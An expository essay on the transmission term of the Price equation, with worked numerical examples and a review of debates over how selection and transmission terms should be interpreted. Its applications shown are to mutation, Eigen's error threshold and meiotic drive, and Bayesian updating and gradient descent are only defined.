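# What the transmission term of the Price equation represents in evolution, Bayesian inference and gradient learning

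## The Price equation and its two terms

The Price equation is a mathematical identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait value into two parts. The selection term is the change that occurs because some members leave more descendants than others. The transmission term is the change that occurs because descendants differ from their ancestors. The algebra doesn't require genes or living members, and researchers have also applied the equation in epidemiology, economics, information theory and the study of learning.

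George Price (1922–1975) worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and developed computers at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London. He presented his equation in three papers. *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a two-page note in *Nature*, dealt with changes in gene frequency. A 1972 paper extended the mathematics to groups of individuals and to groups within groups. Price wrote the most general account, *The Nature of Selection*, in about 1971, but it was not published until 1995. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank recounts finding the manuscript among the papers of W. D. Hamilton, a biologist who had worked closely with Price. In the manuscript, Price complained that each science handled selection problems in its own way, and he looked for a single definition of selection that would fit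 picked apples, growing crystals and breeding hens.

### Deriving the equation

The Price equation compares an earlier population with a later one, assuming we know which members of the later population descend from which members of the earlier one. Each member of the earlier population has a label i, which can stand for one individual or for a whole type, such as everyone of a certain height.

The population share qᵢ is the fraction of the earlier population that i makes up, so the shares add to one. The trait zᵢ is any number we can attach to i, such as a height, a count of copies of a gene, or even the squared distance from the average height. In the later population, q′ᵢ is the fraction that descends from i, and z′ᵢ is the average trait value of those descendants. If a child has two parents, we count half of the child as a descendant of each parent.

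Relative fitness, wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, is the factor by which a share grows or shrinks. If wᵢ = 2, i's descendants have twice the share that i had. The average relative fitness is always one, because Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ q′ᵢ = 1. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) uses this convention. Many other papers, including Price's own, instead use the number of offspring and divide by the average number.

The change in the average trait is the later average minus the earlier one:

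Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now subtract and add the same quantity, Σ q′ᵢzᵢ, which is the average we would see if the shares had changed and the traits had not:

Δz̄ = (Σ q′ᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + (Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ q′ᵢzᵢ)

Write Δqᵢ for q′ᵢ − qᵢ and Δzᵢ for z′ᵢ − zᵢ, and the two brackets become

Δz̄ = Σ Δqᵢzᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ

or, with the lists of shares and traits written as vectors, Δz̄ = Δq·z + q′·Δz. That is already the Price equation. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives it in one line from the product rule for finite differences, which splits the change in any product bx into bΔx + x′Δb.

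The better-known form needs only the definition of fitness. Since q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ, the first sum is Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ, or E(wz) − E(z), where E stands for the average over the earlier population. Because E(w) = 1, we can write this as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), and that is the definition of the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far high fitness goes together with high trait values. The second sum is Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ, which is E(wΔz). So

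Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

with the selection term first and the transmission term second.

### Apples, with numbers

In one of Price's illustrations, somebody picks seven of twelve apples. The other five are still counted, as "empty packages" with a later share of zero, so that every apple before the choice has a counterpart after it. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, adds a shopper whose handling damages the fruit. Four apples are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that quality runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that the shopper handles all four apples, which lowers the quality of each by 0.1, and then takes the two best.

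| Apple | Quality before, z | Share in the shop, q | Share in the basket, q′ | Relative fitness, w | Quality after handling, z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 |

Average quality was 0.5 in the shop and is 0.6 in the basket, a rise of 0.1. The selection term measures the effect of choosing. It is the sum of each apple's change in share times its original quality: −0.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The covariance is also 0.2, since E(wz) is 0.7 and the average quality in the shop is 0.5. The transmission term, which measures the effect of handling, is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.1.

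The two averages alone are not enough to calculate the two terms, because a less choosy shopper who handled the apples more gently might also go home with a basket averaging 0.6. We also need to know what happened to each apple.

Price (1970) gave a similar example from education. If a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ, and the course does not change IQs, the covariance term alone gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it. If IQs change during the course, the second term is also needed.

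Luck also affects the first term. A blindfolded shopper would seldom pick a basket of exactly average quality, so the covariance would usually be slightly above or below zero even though she had no preference. Price refused to call random picking selection. Gardner removes the luck by averaging fitness over all possible outcomes. This report defines fitness by actual shares, so the first term still includes luck.

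### Why fitness weights the second term

Bruising on the two rejected apples doesn't affect the basket, because those apples have a fitness of zero and their losses therefore get zero weight. Suppose they are softer and lose 0.2 each, while the two good ones still lose 0.1 each. The plain average loss across the shop is now 0.15, but the fitness-weighted loss is still 0.1 and the basket is unchanged.

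Frank has a biological version. Most members of a population pass on their trait faithfully. A few are very sick, and would pass it on with a heavy bias if they had offspring, but they have none. The unweighted average E(Δz) is then well away from zero, while E(wΔz) is zero, which is the bias that actually occurred. (The unweighted average does have its place in another split of the same total, with a different selection term to match.)

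The transmission term depends on who reproduces as well as on how copying works. If the sick began to reproduce, the term would move away from zero even though nobody's copying had changed.

### Why descendants count under their ancestor

Individuals in the later population are labelled by their ancestor's type, even if they don't resemble it. Mann gives the example of a population with two types, one 160 cm tall and the other 170 cm. If a parent of the short type has a child who grows to 170 cm because of a mutation, that child still counts towards z′₁, the average height of the short type's descendants.

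An example shows the reason for the rule. Suppose two short parents (160 cm) and two tall parents (170 cm) each have one child, and one short parent's child grows to 170 cm. Average height rises from 165 cm to 167.5 cm. If we count children by their parent's type, each type keeps half the population, every fitness is 1, and the selection term is zero. The short parents' children average 165 cm, 5 cm more than their parents. Because the short type makes up half the population, the transmission term is 2.5 cm, which accounts for the whole change.

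If we count descendants by resemblance, the tall type has grown from half to three quarters of the population. Its "fitness" is 1.5, the short type's is 0.5, and the covariance is 2.5 cm. All of the change now looks like selection, even though everyone had the same number of children. With this way of counting, the transmission term would be zero in every case, because each descendant would be assigned to the class it already matched.

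The rule does require every member of the later population to have an ancestor in the earlier one. Immigrants and wholly new ideas have none, and Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for them.

### A description of a change already made

Every number in the apple table came from looking in the basket. In general, fitness can't be calculated from the earlier population alone, because it is the ratio of later share to earlier share. The result of one step also isn't enough to calculate the next. For example, knowing that the basket averages 0.6 does not tell us which apple the shopper will eat first.

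Biologists call a description "dynamically sufficient" if it contains enough information to work out each following generation in turn. Frank argues that this is a property of the assumptions a person brings to the Price equation, not of the equation itself. One can assume a rule for fitness and a rule for how offspring differ from parents, put both into the equation, and deduce the next population. Or one can start from two observed populations, with the lines of descent between them, and work back to the fitnesses. With the same assumptions as an ordinary population genetics model, the equation gives the same predictions, and without assumptions it gives none. Price had already written in 1970 that the covariance was no help in numerical calculation but a great help in reasoning about evolution.

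### Is an identity any use?

*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history that draws on letters of the period, reports that Price told Hamilton in August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from properties of the population. By the late 1970s Hamilton was wondering whether his and Price's liking for the method was a mental quirk.

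The economist Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues later criticized the equation publicly in a 2012 paper, *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*. They compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's recipe for success, which is to score one more goal than the opponent. The recipe is always true but doesn't help a team win. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield also criticized the equation in their book *SuperCooperators* (2011), writing that people who use it can believe they have built a model when they have only rearranged symbols.

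Gardner accepts the football comparison but uses it to defend the equation. A child who has never seen the game and asks how to win needs that answer, because it states the aim of the game. In his view, the Price equation defines selection, and a definition can cover every case, which no model with particular assumptions can do. Frank notes that he himself called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995 and meant no insult. He argues that much of mathematics consists of writing one object in two ways, and that what matters is whether the second way reveals something. He grants that the equation is the wrong tool for many problems.

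That seems a fair answer to the joke, but it is a less complete answer to an objection that van Veelen has made since, first in *The problem with the price equation* (2020). He argues that the equation is so general that its terms lose their meaning. He objects to a common way of rewriting the selection term as the variance of the trait times the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against trait. For the apples, the variance is 0.05 and the slope is 4, so the product is 0.2, which is exactly the selection term. But the slope does not describe any of the individual apples, and the same line assigns apple 1 a fitness of −0.2, which is impossible.

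Van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows the same thing on a larger scale. He simulated 27,500 parents whose expected number of offspring rose with the square of a genetic score, with no linear effect. The usual straight-line version of the equation returned a linear effect of 0.984. A version with a squared term returned 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared one, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Both versions held because both are identities. There are indefinitely many such identities, all equally general, so a version isn't informative just because it is true in every case. Van Veelen proposes choosing the version that fits how fitness really depends on the trait. However, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, observes that his method does not predict the outcome of selection either.

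Parents and offspring were identical in that simulation, so the transmission term was zero throughout. The objection is to reading a cause into the slope, and it doesn't undermine the division into selection and transmission. But the same warning applies to the transmission term. Frank himself now describes the related split of a regression as pure description, which takes on a causal meaning only with further assumptions. The transmission term is defined as whatever the selection term leaves out, which Frank says could include new sources of food and a stroke of lightning, so one has to examine the process to learn what the term contains.

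### Bayesian updating and gradient descent

Price counted both trial-and-error learning and the use of experiments to eliminate rival hypotheses as cases of selection. Two procedures of this general kind, both from outside biology, need defining here.

Bayesian updating revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses when new data arrive. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add to one.

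Gradient descent is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model performs. Each step computes the slope of the loss for each parameter θ, with the others held fixed, and then moves every parameter a short way downhill: θ′ = θ − η × slope, where η controls the step size.

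## Choices that decide what falls into the transmission term

Computing the two terms for a real process requires first deciding what the members of the population are, which later members descend from which earlier ones, which number to use as the trait, how long an interval to cover, and which of two forms of the equation to use. The remaining step is to find w and Δz for each member and take the averages. Changing how the members or lines of descent are defined, or switching to the other form of the equation, divides the same total change differently between the two terms. Changing the trait or the interval can also change the total.

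### The members

Suppose twenty animals live in two groups of ten. Some are altruists, which reduce their own reproduction by helping their neighbours. Each child has one parent and inherits that parent's type. The trait value is 1 for altruists and 0 for the others, so its average is the share of altruists.

| Group | Altruists | Children of altruists | Other animals | Children of other animals |
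|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The share of altruists falls from 10 in 20 to 9 in 20, a change of −0.05. When the members are individual animals, no child differs from its parent, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term is −0.05.

Now suppose the members are the two groups, and each group's trait is its share of altruists. Group A starts at 0.8 and produces three quarters of the next generation. Group B starts at 0.2 and produces the other quarter. The selection term is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.15. The share of altruists drops from 0.8 to 0.6 among A's descendants and from 0.2 to zero among B's, so the transmission term is −0.2. The whole transmission term comes from altruists having fewer children than others in their group, which most people would call selection. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the selection term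 as selection between groups and the transmission term as selection between individuals within groups.

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes certain yeasts in which shortened copies of the mitochondrial genome replicate faster than full-length ones and can spread through a cell, even though they lower the cell's fitness. This spread goes into the transmission term if the members of the population are cells, and into the selection term if they are mitochondrial genomes. The algebra works for any grouping, including one with no biological meaning, so a within-group component in the transmission term is not evidence that the groups matter. If a population has only one member, the covariance is zero and the transmission term contains all of the change.

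### The lines of descent

In the example of the short and tall parents, we knew who descended from whom, but in culture and learning there may be no such record. Suppose two piano teachers practise for 0 and 10 hours a week, and their one pupil practises for 8. The average rises from 5 hours to 8. The share of this rise that counts as selection depends on how we divide credit for the pupil between the teachers.

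| Credit to the 0-hour teacher | Credit to the 10-hour teacher | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 5 | −2 |

*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) builds this kind of partial credit into the equation. It gives each pair of an earlier and a later measurement a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the link between them. A measurement can belong to both the earlier and the later set, as when people on social media influence each other. Fitness is the average strength of a measurement's links to later ones, and the transmission term is the average gap between the later values and the values that the links predict. For learning by reward, Borgstede makes the strength of the links proportional to the reward that went with each earlier act. He grants that influence between people will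 often be hard to measure. The transmission term depends on the link strengths, so its size is also a guess when those strengths have to be guessed.

### The trait

A gardener has four plants. Two have genes for a height of 50 cm and two have genes for 70 cm. In each pair, one plant grows in poor soil, which makes it 10 cm shorter, and the other grows in rich soil, which makes it 10 cm taller, so the four plants are 40, 60, 60 and 80 cm tall. The gardener takes cuttings only from the tallest plant and grows them in mixed soil, where they average 70 cm.

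If the trait is height, the selection term is 80 − 60 = 20 cm and the transmission term is 70 − 80 = −10 cm. If the trait is the genetic part of height, the selection term is 10 cm and the transmission term is zero. The −10 cm comes from a soil effect that the cuttings did not inherit, rather than from a copying error. The soil had added 10 cm to the tallest plant's height.

Frank treats the general case, z = g + ε, where parents pass on g but not ε. Then Δz = −ε, and the transmission term is −Cov(w, ε). This leads to the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection is the selection term for the visible trait multiplied by heritability, the genetic share of the variance. In this example heritability is one half, so the response is 20 × 0.5 = 10 cm.

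Frank adds that people often look for a trait that stays stable between ancestor and descendant so that the transmission term becomes zero. A zero term may therefore reflect a well-chosen trait. Conversely, in Bayesian updating, using a hypothesis's likelihood as its trait can make a zero term nonzero, because new data change the likelihoods.

### The interval

Two bacteria have no resistance to a drug, so z = 0 for both. Each divides once, and a mutation makes one of the four daughter cells resistant, with z = 1. After a dose of the drug, the resistant cell has five descendants and the other three have one each.

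If we split the history into two intervals, the average rises from 0 to 0.25 in the first, entirely through transmission, and from 0.25 to 0.625 in the second, entirely through selection. If we treat it as one interval, the members are the two founders. They had the same trait value, so the covariance is zero and the entire 0.625 is transmission. The drug's effect has therefore moved from the selection term to the transmission term, although the cells' history is the same.

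Similarly, Frank points out that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round between them, the more the transmission term dominates. One animal generation also contains many cell divisions. Males of several species seem to have a higher mutation rate than females, probably because the cells that produce sperm divide more often.

### Two ways of writing the equation

The transmission term contains fitness, but there is a way to take it out. By the definition of covariance, and since average fitness is one, E(wΔz) = Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz). Adding Cov(w, Δz) to Cov(w, z) gives Cov(w, z′), so

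Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

We call this the unweighted form, and Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz) the weighted form. In the following example, two types each make up half of the population.

| | z | w | Δz | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The average goes from 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, a rise of 0.15. In the weighted form, Cov(w, z) is 0.25 and E(wΔz) is −0.1. This fitness-weighted average is negative because type 2, whose z falls, has three times as many descendants as type 1. In the unweighted form, Cov(w, z′) is 0.15 and E(Δz) is zero because the two types change by equal and opposite amounts.

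Someone who knows how mutation works in a species, and has reason to think it independent of fitness, can calculate the unweighted term, E(Δz), without knowing who reproduced. Frank reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha preferred the unweighted form because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. But the covariance in that form contains z′, so differences between ancestors and descendants affect both terms. Economists face a similar choice when they split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in education and a part due to differences in how much that education pays. Frank notes that they have argued for decades about which group to use as the reference.

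The unweighted form is also harder to apply to members that leave no descendants, because they have no z′. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price Equation and the Causal Analysis of Evolutionary Change*, describe three conventions for assigning them a Δz. Suppose that type 1 in the example has no offspring and type 2 has a fitness of 2, so the total change is 0.3 and E(wΔz) is −0.2. If we follow Price and set type 1's Δz to zero, E(Δz) is −0.1. If we give it the average Δz of those that did reproduce, E(Δz) is −0.2. If we give it the +0.2 that its offspring would have shown, E(Δz) is zero. The weighted form is the same under all three conventions because type 1's Δz gets a weight of zero, which is a good reason to keep the name "transmission term" for E(wΔz).

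The forms are easy to mix up. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, pairs Cov(w, z) with the unweighted average of Δz, which is correct only if fitness and Δz are uncorrelated. For the two types above, this pairing would give 0.25 instead of 0.15. Borgstede's equation is written the same way, but he takes the second average over the descendants, which has the same effect as weighting the ancestors by fitness.

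### Where luck goes

Only part of genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies, belongs in the transmission term, though summaries of the Price equation often assign all of it there. Okasha and Otsuka list drift beside mutation as a kind of biased transmission, and the study of online communities calls everything outside the selection term "stochastic forces". Two small populations show why drift has to be divided between the terms. An animal has two copies of a gene and puts one into each egg or sperm. Let z be the fraction of a parent's copies that are version A, and suppose that A has no effect on anything.

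Suppose a population has two parents, each with one copy of A, so z is 0.5 for both. Each contributes two successful eggs or sperm, and by chance three of the four carry A. The frequency of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The parents have equal fitness, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.25.

In the other population, one parent has two copies of A and the other has none. By luck, the first contributes three eggs or sperm and the second contributes one. The frequency of A again rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This time every egg or sperm matches its parent, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term is 0.25.

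Drift can enter either term. Luck in the number of offspring goes into the selection term, because w is the share of descendants that a member actually had. Luck in which copy of a gene a parent passes on goes into the transmission term. In Frank's example of a lightning strike, lightning that kills an animal before it can breed changes w, so its effect goes into the selection term. Lightning contributes to the transmission term only if it changes what the descendants are like.

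With Gardner's expected fitness, the selection term in the second population would be zero, and so would the total change, because his equation gives the expected change. Combining expected fitness with the actual change leaves a remainder of 0.25. This remainder is the covariance of the trait with the difference between actual and expected fitness. It needs its own term, since every copy was faithful and calling it transmission would be wrong.

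Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, also works with the expected change before anyone has reproduced, and treats both the number of offspring and their traits as random quantities. His equation has four parts:

- the covariance between the trait and expected relative fitness;
- the covariance, across parents, between expected Δz and expected relative fitness;
- the covariance between Δz and relative fitness within a single parent, averaged over all parents;
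- the average expected Δz.

Luck in offspring number can push a population in a particular direction. Relative fitness is a parent's number of offspring divided by the population's average, and that average also depends partly on luck. For example, a population might consist of one individual that always leaves one descendant and another that leaves two with a probability of 0.52 and otherwise none, an average of 1.04. The steady type's share rises from a half to one if the other leaves none, and falls to a third if the other leaves two. On average it rises to about 0.65, although the steady type has the lower expected number of offspring. Rice doesn't call this selection, because he reserves that word for differences in expected offspring that the trait causes, but it is still part of the covariance between trait and fitness. In a constant environment, the effect fades as the population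 grows.

Rice regards the covariance within a single parent as having no counterpart in Price's equation. This covariance matters when having more offspring changes what they are like, for example when a bird with a larger brood has less food for each chick, so the chicks grow up smaller. But averaging E(wΔz) over all possible outcomes, as Gardner does, produces the same covariance, so it seems better to treat it as a part of the transmission term that cannot be detected from a single observed outcome.

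### Whether the terms correspond to causes

Birds that lay their eggs early in the season typically raise more young, and laying date is partly heritable, yet laying dates often do not get earlier. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, give the usual explanation: birds in good condition both lay earlier and raise more young, so the early date itself does not produce the extra chicks. The selection term for laying date in the Price equation is still non-zero, and if the average date does not change, the transmission term must cancel it exactly. Both terms are correct, but they do not imply that a force of equal strength is opposing selection for early laying.

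The same problem arises with groups. A herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer even if each animal's success depends only on its own speed. The covariance between groups is then positive, although belonging to a fast herd does not help a deer.

Okasha and Otsuka propose measuring how much difference each process makes by imagining the population without it and with everything else the same. In the example of the two types, removing the differences between ancestors and descendants means setting Δz to zero. The change would have been 0.25 instead of 0.15, so those differences contributed −0.1, which is E(wΔz). Removing selection means giving both types a fitness of one. The change would have been zero, so selection contributed 0.15, which is Cov(w, z′). The two contributions add up to 0.05, but the actual change was 0.15.

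The discrepancy arises because both contributions include Cov(w, Δz), which is −0.1. This covariance is an interaction, since the type with more descendants is also the type whose descendants lose trait value. The two contributions add up to the total change only when the covariance is zero. Okasha and Otsuka think it is roughly zero in large populations where every member reproduces and where mutation and sampling error are the only sources of difference. So in general, neither form of the equation divides the total change between two separate causes.

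The test also depends on assumptions about what affects what, which Okasha and Otsuka draw as a graph with arrows. In their standard graph, the parent's trait affects both its fitness and its offspring's trait, and no arrow runs from fitness to the offspring's trait. This graph fails for a gene they describe, which raises fertility but also makes its carriers move to a high-radiation area, lowering their survival and increasing mutation. Because this move affects both fitness and transmission, the terms no longer match separate mechanisms.

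They call the absence of an arrow from fitness to offspring biologically realistic. That seems fair for gene frequencies, which are their subject, but it is doubtful for body size, because in Rice's example of large broods of small chicks, the number of offspring does affect their size.

Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka's own reasoning points to hidden common causes, which would make the effects impossible to estimate, and that they then ignore these causes for simplicity. Okasha and Otsuka do explicitly assume, for simplicity, that no hidden factor links fitness to the offspring's trait, and this weakens their later claims about heritability. The objection doesn't affect the finding that −0.1 and 0.15 don't add up to the total, which is arithmetic once one accepts the two imagined populations.

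Glymour also thinks the use of imagined populations is poorly justified. The objection has some merit, since Okasha and Otsuka admit that there are many ways to make the covariance zero. They choose equal fitness for everyone as the simplest, but a different choice would give a different figure.

He would rather use partial derivatives of the right-hand side, which give the rate at which the total changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the two types, the derivative with respect to type 2's Δz is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so an extra loss of 0.01 in that type's descendants would lower the final average by 0.0075. For type 1 the derivative is 0.25. These derivatives are useful, and calculating them does not require a comparison with a population without selection. But they do not show how much of the 0.15 is due to selection, and using them this way again involves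 a causal assumption, that fitness would stay the same while Δz changed.

Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, generalizes his objection to straight-line slopes. He derives a separate Price-like equation for every statistical model of how fitness depends on a genetic score, provided the model includes a constant and a linear term. Choosing the right model takes enough data. If a parent with a gene has two offspring and a parent without it has none, the slope of fitness on the gene is exactly 2, but two parents are far too few to tell whether the gene or luck caused the difference.

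However, all of van Veelen's equations have the same E(wΔp), where p is the genetic score, and the same total covariance. Changing the statistical model therefore doesn't move anything into or out of the transmission term, though changing the members, the trait or the form can.

### Checking a claim that something is in the transmission term

Anyone who says that mutation, drift, exploration or some other X is in the transmission term should be able to answer these questions.

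1. What are the members, and who decided which descendants belong to which? If X is competition between the parts of a member, it moves to the selection term once the parts become the members.
2. What is the trait? X may disappear from the term if one tracks only the part that descendants inherit.
3. How long is the interval? Selection among a member's descendants during a long interval is part of that member's Δz.
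4. Does the claim concern E(wΔz) or E(Δz)? If it concerns E(Δz), what value did the childless members get?
5. Does X change how many descendants a member has, what they are like, or both? Only a change in what they are like can put something into a transmission term that was empty.
6. If the term is zero, did nothing change, or did the changes cancel?
7. Does the claim go beyond bookkeeping and say that X caused that much of the change? If so, what would the population have looked like without X, and would the fitnesses have been the same?

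## Genetics: mutation, segregation and recombination

Short accounts of the Price equation often put mutation and recombination in the transmission term. *Derivation of the Price equation*, a supplement to a zoology article, also includes the effects of growing up in a different environment from one's parents. Whether mutation and recombination belong in the term depends on the trait. Mutation can change the frequency of an allele, which is one version of a gene. Recombination puts existing alleles together in new combinations, so it can change the frequency of a combination but not of any single allele.

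### Mutation

Suppose a gene has two alleles, one normal and one harmful. The members of the population are the individual copies of the gene, with z = 1 for a harmful copy and z = 0 for a normal one. The average of z is then the frequency of the harmful allele, q. When a normal copy reproduces, the new copy is harmful with probability u, and when a harmful copy reproduces, the new copy is normal with probability v.

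The descendants of normal copies have an average trait of u instead of 0, so their Δz is u. The descendants of harmful copies average 1 − v instead of 1, so their Δz is −v. The transmission term weights these two numbers by the share of the next generation that descends from each type:

E(wΔz) = u(1 − q\*) − vq\*

Here q\* is the share that descends from harmful copies, which is q times their relative fitness.

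Without selection, q\* equals q. Suppose u is 0.00001 (one in 100,000) and v is 0.000001 (one in a million). While the harmful allele is rare, the transmission term is about +0.00001 per generation. It shrinks as the allele spreads and reaches zero at q = u/(u + v), or about 0.91. Mutation continues at that point, but the changes in the two directions cancel. Among eleven million copies, ten million are harmful and one million are normal, and about ten of each mutate into the other per generation.

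Selection affects the term through q\*. If harmful copies leave no descendants, q\* is zero and the term equals u, whatever the rate of back mutation.

### The balance between mutation and selection

Now suppose that a harmful copy leaves 1 − s descendants for every one that a normal copy leaves, and ignore back mutation. The average number of descendants is 1 − sq, and dividing by it gives the relative fitnesses. The two terms are

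Cov(w, z) = −sq(1 − q)/(1 − sq)

E(wΔz) = u(1 − q)/(1 − sq)

They cancel when sq = u, so the harmful allele settles at a frequency of u/s. If the allele reduces fitness by s = 0.01 and the mutation rate u is 0.00001, its frequency settles at 0.001. The theory of this balance goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927, and Frank derives it from the Price equation in a similar way.

| Frequency of the harmful allele | Selection term (millionths) | Transmission term (millionths) | Total change (millionths) |
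|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −901 | +9 | −892 |
| 0.01 | −99 | +10 | −89 |
| 0.001 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | −1 | +10 | +9 |

The transmission term hardly varies, because nearly all copies are normal and can mutate. The selection term shrinks as the harmful allele becomes rarer, because there are fewer copies to remove.

In organisms with two copies of each gene, a harmful allele may be recessive, doing damage only when both copies are harmful. Under random mating, a harmful copy is paired with another with probability q, so the average fitness loss per copy falls from s to sq. Mutation and selection then balance when sq² = u, or q = √(u/s). With the same values of u and s as before, q is about 0.032, roughly 32 times the earlier frequency.

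### Selection compared with faulty copying

When the selection and transmission terms have opposite signs, Frank measures their balance with R = log(−selection term/transmission term). With base-10 logarithms, R is 2 in the first row of the table and 1, 0 and −1 in the next three.

He introduced the ratio to make sense of the biologist George Williams's 1966 definition of a gene as any hereditary information with a "selection bias equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change". Endogenous change arises in the information itself, as mutation does. The idea is that selection can shape something only if copying errors don't scramble it first.

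The table shows why Williams's definition is hard to apply. Selection is a hundred times as strong as mutation when the harmful allele has a frequency of 0.1, but the two are equal at the balance. Taken literally, the definition would exclude any gene that had reached this balance, including one that selection had kept functional for a million years. Frank considers a weaker reading, in which selection only has to be the stronger force at some frequency. He finds that this makes a clear idea confusing, and he prefers to use the ratio to study particular cases.

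One could instead compare s with u directly. Their ratio is 1,000 in this example and doesn't change with frequency, which seems closer to what Williams wanted. If s is smaller than u, the transmission term is larger than the selection term at every frequency, and without back mutation the harmful allele takes over.

The chemist Manfred Eigen applied the same comparison to the first replicating molecules, which had no enzymes to correct copying errors. In Frank's version, if a sequence has n units, each with an error rate u, and each error lowers fitness by s, the expected loss of fitness per replication is n × u × s. If this loss exceeds the maximum fitness, which Frank sets to one, selection can't offset it, so n must be below 1/(us). This limit, Eigen's error threshold, is 200 units when u = 0.01 and s = 0.5. It creates a paradox, because accurate copying requires enzymes, a sequence that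 codes for enzymes has to be long, and a long sequence can't survive without accurate copying.

Frank's formula implies that the more harmful each error is, the shorter the sequence has to be. We get a different limit if we follow only the best sequence, which Eigen called the master sequence. Let z be 1 for the master and 0 for everything else. Suppose the master replicates σ times as fast as the others, and let Q = (1 − u)ⁿ be the probability of a perfect copy. When the master's share x is small, the selection term is about (σ − 1)x and the transmission term is about −σ(1 − Q)x. Their sum is positive only if σQ is greater than 1.

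If the master replicates twice as fast as the rest and u = 0.01, Q must be above one half, so the sequence can have at most 68 units. Under this limit, a larger advantage permits a longer sequence. Frank's limit differs because it is the length at which losses from errors would use up all of fitness, rather than the length at which the master disappears. A population of mutants could survive the loss of the master. Eigen called the mixture of a master and its mutants a quasispecies, which Frank regards as another name for the ordinary balance between mutation and selection.

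### Segregation and meiotic drive

Meiosis is the kind of cell division that puts one of a parent's two copies of each gene into an egg or sperm. To study it, let the members be individuals, and let z be the fraction of an individual's two copies that are allele A. A homozygote has two identical copies, so without mutation it passes on exactly what it has. A heterozygote has one A and one a, so its z is 0.5. If it passes on A with probability k, its eggs or sperm average k. The transmission term is

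E(wΔz) = H(k − ½)

where H is the share of the next generation's gene copies that comes from heterozygotes. In fair meiosis k is one half, so the expected term is zero.

*The Price Equation* (2015) quotes Price's statement that the transmission term vanishes when meiosis and fertilization are random with respect to the gene, apart from sampling effects. It describes the statement as hard to follow, because in sexual reproduction offspring differ from their parents even without mutation. But these differences cancel. If an AA parent and an aa parent have a child, the child is Aa. If we measure Δz on the whole child, it is −0.5 for the AA parent and +0.5 for the aa parent, and each parent gets credit for half of the child. If we measure it on the egg and the sperm instead, it is zero for both parents.

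Some alleles get into more than half of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. If heterozygotes make up half of the population, everyone reproduces equally, and heterozygotes pass on allele A 60% of the time instead of 50%, the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the frequency of A rises by five percentage points.

Drive can keep a harmful allele common. Suppose A starts at a frequency of one half in a population that mates at random, and AA individuals have 40% fewer offspring than the others. A quarter of the population is AA, half is Aa and a quarter is aa. The selection term is −0.056 and the transmission term is +0.056, so the frequency doesn't change. The transmission term is larger than 0.05 because heterozygotes now produce five ninths of the next generation instead of half. In general, if AA individuals have a fraction s fewer offspring than the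 others, the two terms balance when the frequency of A is (2k − 1)/s, provided this is less than one.

In the earlier example where A did not reduce its carriers' fitness, we could also have treated gene copies as the members of the population. The A copies in heterozygotes would then have a fitness of 1.2 and the a copies 0.8, and the selection term would account for the entire 0.05 rise in A's frequency. Frank therefore classes drive as selection within individuals.

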